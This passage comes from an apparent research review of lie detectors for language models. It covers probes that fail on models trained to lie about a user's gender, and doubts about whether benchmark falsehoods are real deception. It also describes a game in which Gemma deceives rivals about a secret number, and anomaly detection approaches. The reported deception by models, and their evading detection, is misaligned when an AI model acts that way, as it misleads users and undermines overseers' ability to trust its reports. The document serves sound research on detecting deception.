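| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Output probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the first probe's collapse is again due to its threshold, since it still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time on the trained models. The second probe reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about its last message. It did well when a prompt, instead of training, made a model hide the user's gender, which suggests that training made the lie harder to detect. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs and had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

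They distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many tools for auditing a model, and moderate accuracy is enough. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. The strong hope is the closer of the two to ELK and to the deception detector that the DeepMind team had wanted to build from CCS.

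Production probes are built for a more modest purpose. Kramár and colleagues found that probes for Gemini perform poorly on long texts and conversations with many turns, even though the people who train the probes know exactly what they want to detect.

### The shortage of genuine lies

Labels help only if they are correct, and it is hard to show that a model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

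Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without representing what Alice will believe. Telling the difference requires varying the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes with the target's beliefs.

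A model may also say something false because it is writing lines for a character, which is not lying. In one benchmark, the model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House where there has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all was well, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed in the situation at all.

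A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When Gemini made false claims because of the benchmark's fictional prompts, one sentence telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop them. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its statement was false but honest, and a detector that didn't flag it would be correct.

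Researchers have looked for more natural cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that won't state certain facts because of censorship, and tests probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type on their false statements. The developers' censorship produces these falsehoods, so researchers don't have to invent a story or train a model to lie, but they still have to show that the model knows the fact it denies.

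### What a labelled probe measures

Probes trained with labels also confused truth with other features. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many lie detectors track obedience instead of honesty, because the training of commercial models makes the two go together. To test this, they asked "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. They then compared how probes rated "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the existing probes usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, and the exception did far worse than chance on other tests.

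The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus examples in which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, labelling each reply as correct or incorrect. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B played characters such as flat-earthers, and the new probe ranked true replies above false ones 97.6% of the time. Its perfect scores on the test for obedience are less impressive, because the training examples were chosen to separate obedience from truth. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for misleading features almost perfectly, but still tended to rank false replies above true ones under the character prompts. Some features that mislead probes therefore remain unidentified.

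Jayabahu isolated the underlying problem in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. In a version of Gemma 2 that always deceived its rivals, such a probe ranked a secret 1 above a secret 0 in only 0.6% of comparisons when applied to conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the numbers perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's failure did not show that the model had hidden the truth.

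This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. Both readings fit the training data and differ only in the cases that matter, so accuracy on the safe cases can't show which is right. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one ranked the numbers correctly 98.6% of the time and the other 8.0%.

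The remedy requires correct labels from conversations in which the model deceives, and people would lack those labels in the cases they worry about most. The game is also very simple. The secret number appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu could not get a model to deceive reliably when the model had to infer the number.

Other work suggests that searching for a single truth direction was too simple. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) detected deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy at best, then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another. This yielded 20 directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Many of these may sort the texts in the same way, as with Roger's similar experiment on CCS. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile conflicting results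 on whether truth probes work on new subjects. It proposes that some truth directions apply to every subject and others to only one, with many in between. A probe's training data would then determine which directions it finds.

### Explanations and translations of activations

The Alignment Research Center kept working on the worst case. In November 2022, a few weeks before CCS appeared, it had proposed an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, so the failure of CCS did not cause this change of direction. The approach checks whether a model makes a prediction for the usual reason, without having to determine what the model knows. Researchers first collect situations in which the diamond is certainly in the vault and look for an explanation of why the predictor predicts that the camera will show it. For a new plan, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.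 If the prediction has some other cause, such as a tampered camera, they flag the plan even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

For this to work, a computer must be able to find and check explanations of a network's behaviour, which requires a formal definition of an explanation. The center has tried to develop one from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, but it may exist where a proof would be impossibly long.

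A more practical line of research translates activations into ordinary language. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, and its training raises the same question. If people can check the oracle's answers only in easy cases, training may not distinguish an oracle that translates the activations from one that guesses plausibly.

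In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the AI Security Institute note that such tools could in principle show what a model believes even if the belief never appears in its behaviour. They add that in practice it is hard to get evidence that is reliable and general enough, and cite a March 2026 post co-written by Neel Nanda, "Current activation oracles are hard to use".
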